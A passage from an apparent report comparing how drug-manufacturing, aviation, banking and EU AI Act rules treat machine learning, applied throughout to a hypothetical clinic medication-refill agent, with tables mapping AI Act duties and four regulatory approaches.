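However, determinism is a poor test of safety, because a repeatable model can still be wrong about a new input. For example, the permitted image classifier can fail on a kind of glass particle missing from its training data. The draft would also exclude a language model from critical work even if a factory put it behind fixed code that blocks every forbidden action.

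The exclusion is still a proposal and may change, so factories shouldn't treat it as settled law. EMA, the European Medicines Agency, told industry representatives in February 2026 that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments and was under revision, with the final text expected by the end of the year. It held a workshop with outside experts on June 30 and July 1. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that many respondents supported potentially allowing generative AI, and that EMA was reassessing the exclusion. In August, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still listed the annex as unadopted.

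Annex 22 wouldn't apply to a clinic. If a similar rule did, the refill agent's model wouldn't be allowed to decide on renewals, however well it performed in the R3 test.

### Aviation: freeze the model

Aviation regulators have concentrated on machine learning that stays fixed after approval, like a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. Engineers train the network and freeze it before installing it, so it always gives the same output for the same image. The difficulty is showing that it will work on images it was not trained on, such as one of a wet runway at dusk.

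The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal builds on earlier EASA guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. That guidance covers models trained before approval, but not models that keep learning in flight.

EASA's method, learning assurance, adds steps to the usual development process. Engineers define the operating conditions, such as weather, light and runway type. They show that the training and test data cover those conditions, measure how well the trained model handles new data, and verify that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested. Ordinary safety engineering then limits the effects of a wrong output.

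The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA held its consultation. Once a regulator recognises such a standard, applicants can use it to show compliance, much as they use DO-178C for ordinary software. In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in use.

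None of this was written for conversational agents, but the refill agent's maker can borrow two parts. It already freezes the configuration, and it describes the operating conditions as "adults who write in English about 40 common medicines". Showing that the test data cover those conditions is harder. Engineers can list combinations of rain, darkness and runway length, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a patient might describe feeling faint.

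### Banking: outside the guidance

US banks have managed the risks of mathematical models for longer than most industries. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued guidance asking banks to keep an inventory of their models and have independent reviewers challenge each one. The reviewers examine whether the model's design makes sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. To make that comparison for a model that predicts loan defaults, the bank only has to wait to see which borrowers repay.

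In April 2026, the federal bank regulators replaced this guidance with a revised version that excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance isn't enforceable law, and the exclusion neither forbids nor approves these systems. A bank that lets an agent answer customers or move money still has to manage the risks under its general duty to operate safely.

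The old checks would have been hard to apply in full, because a reviewer can ask why a credit model gives weight to income but can't examine a language model's design in the same way. A bank could reasonably keep using independent challenge, the inventory and the comparison with outcomes, which would still work for most agents.

### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching its rules on high-risk systems. A medical device with AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under the EU's medical device rules. Software that makes or informs treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment, so the refill agent would almost certainly be high-risk.

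| Duty under the Act | Matching practice | For the refill agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Hazard analysis and tests | The STPA tables, R1 to R4 and their results |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Representative data | Messages from the patients the agent will serve |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Traceability and the assurance case | Links from each hazard to its test |
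| Logs (Article 12) | Run records | Every tool call, with the configuration number |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Approval and a way to stop | A switch that sends all requests to clinicians |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Statistical tests and a threat model | The miss rate with its upper bound, and the attack tests |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Configuration and change control | Review before each new configuration |
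| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | A monitoring plan | Alarms, sampling and scheduled re-tests |

Article 9 requires makers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. EU law therefore accepts a requirement like R3, which tolerates a stated failure rate, while the draft for drug factories excludes models whose output varies. The Act leaves the acceptable rate and the required level of confidence to the maker, technical standards and the assessor.

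Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to override or stop it, and the maker must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. Separately, the clinic must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act's rule on changes is similar to the FDA's change control plans. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning may change without one in ways that the maker described in advance and the assessor has already examined.

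The Act is also stricter with suppliers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, it has required them to give companies that build on a new model information about its capabilities and limits. The FDA's master file would be voluntary, and only the agency would see it. The European requirement gives the refill agent's maker at least some of the information, which the maker needs for the hazard analysis.

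The high-risk duties were due to start on the same dates as the Act's incident reports, but the supporting standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The maker should track that proposal, but the practices in the table are worth having even if it is adopted, because the device rules already require risk management, validation and monitoring.

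### Four approaches

Regulators' approaches fall into four groups, and a maker can combine them. The refill agent's maker keeps dose changes out of the model's work, freezes each configuration, limits submissions with code, and relies on tests and monitoring for missed symptoms. US banking guidance is not in the table because it takes no position on generative AI.

| Approach | Main example | Legal force and status | Where it falls short |
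|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the model from critical decisions | Draft Annex 22 for drug manufacture | Draft guideline, under revision after the 2025 consultation | Bars products that may perform better than the people or software they would replace |
| Freeze the model and define its operating conditions | EASA's proposal and the SAE and EUROCAE standard | Proposal on which consultation closed in February 2026, and a standard still in draft at that time | A frozen model can still fail on new inputs, and a supplier may withdraw a rented one |
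| Bound and supervise what it does | EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law, with duties for medical devices due from August 2028 under the agreed delay | Supervisors may approve mistakes, and code can't recognise every danger |
| Test before release and monitor afterwards | FDA discussion paper | Not guidance; comments closed in October 2026 | Monitoring comes too late for harms that nobody notices or can undo |
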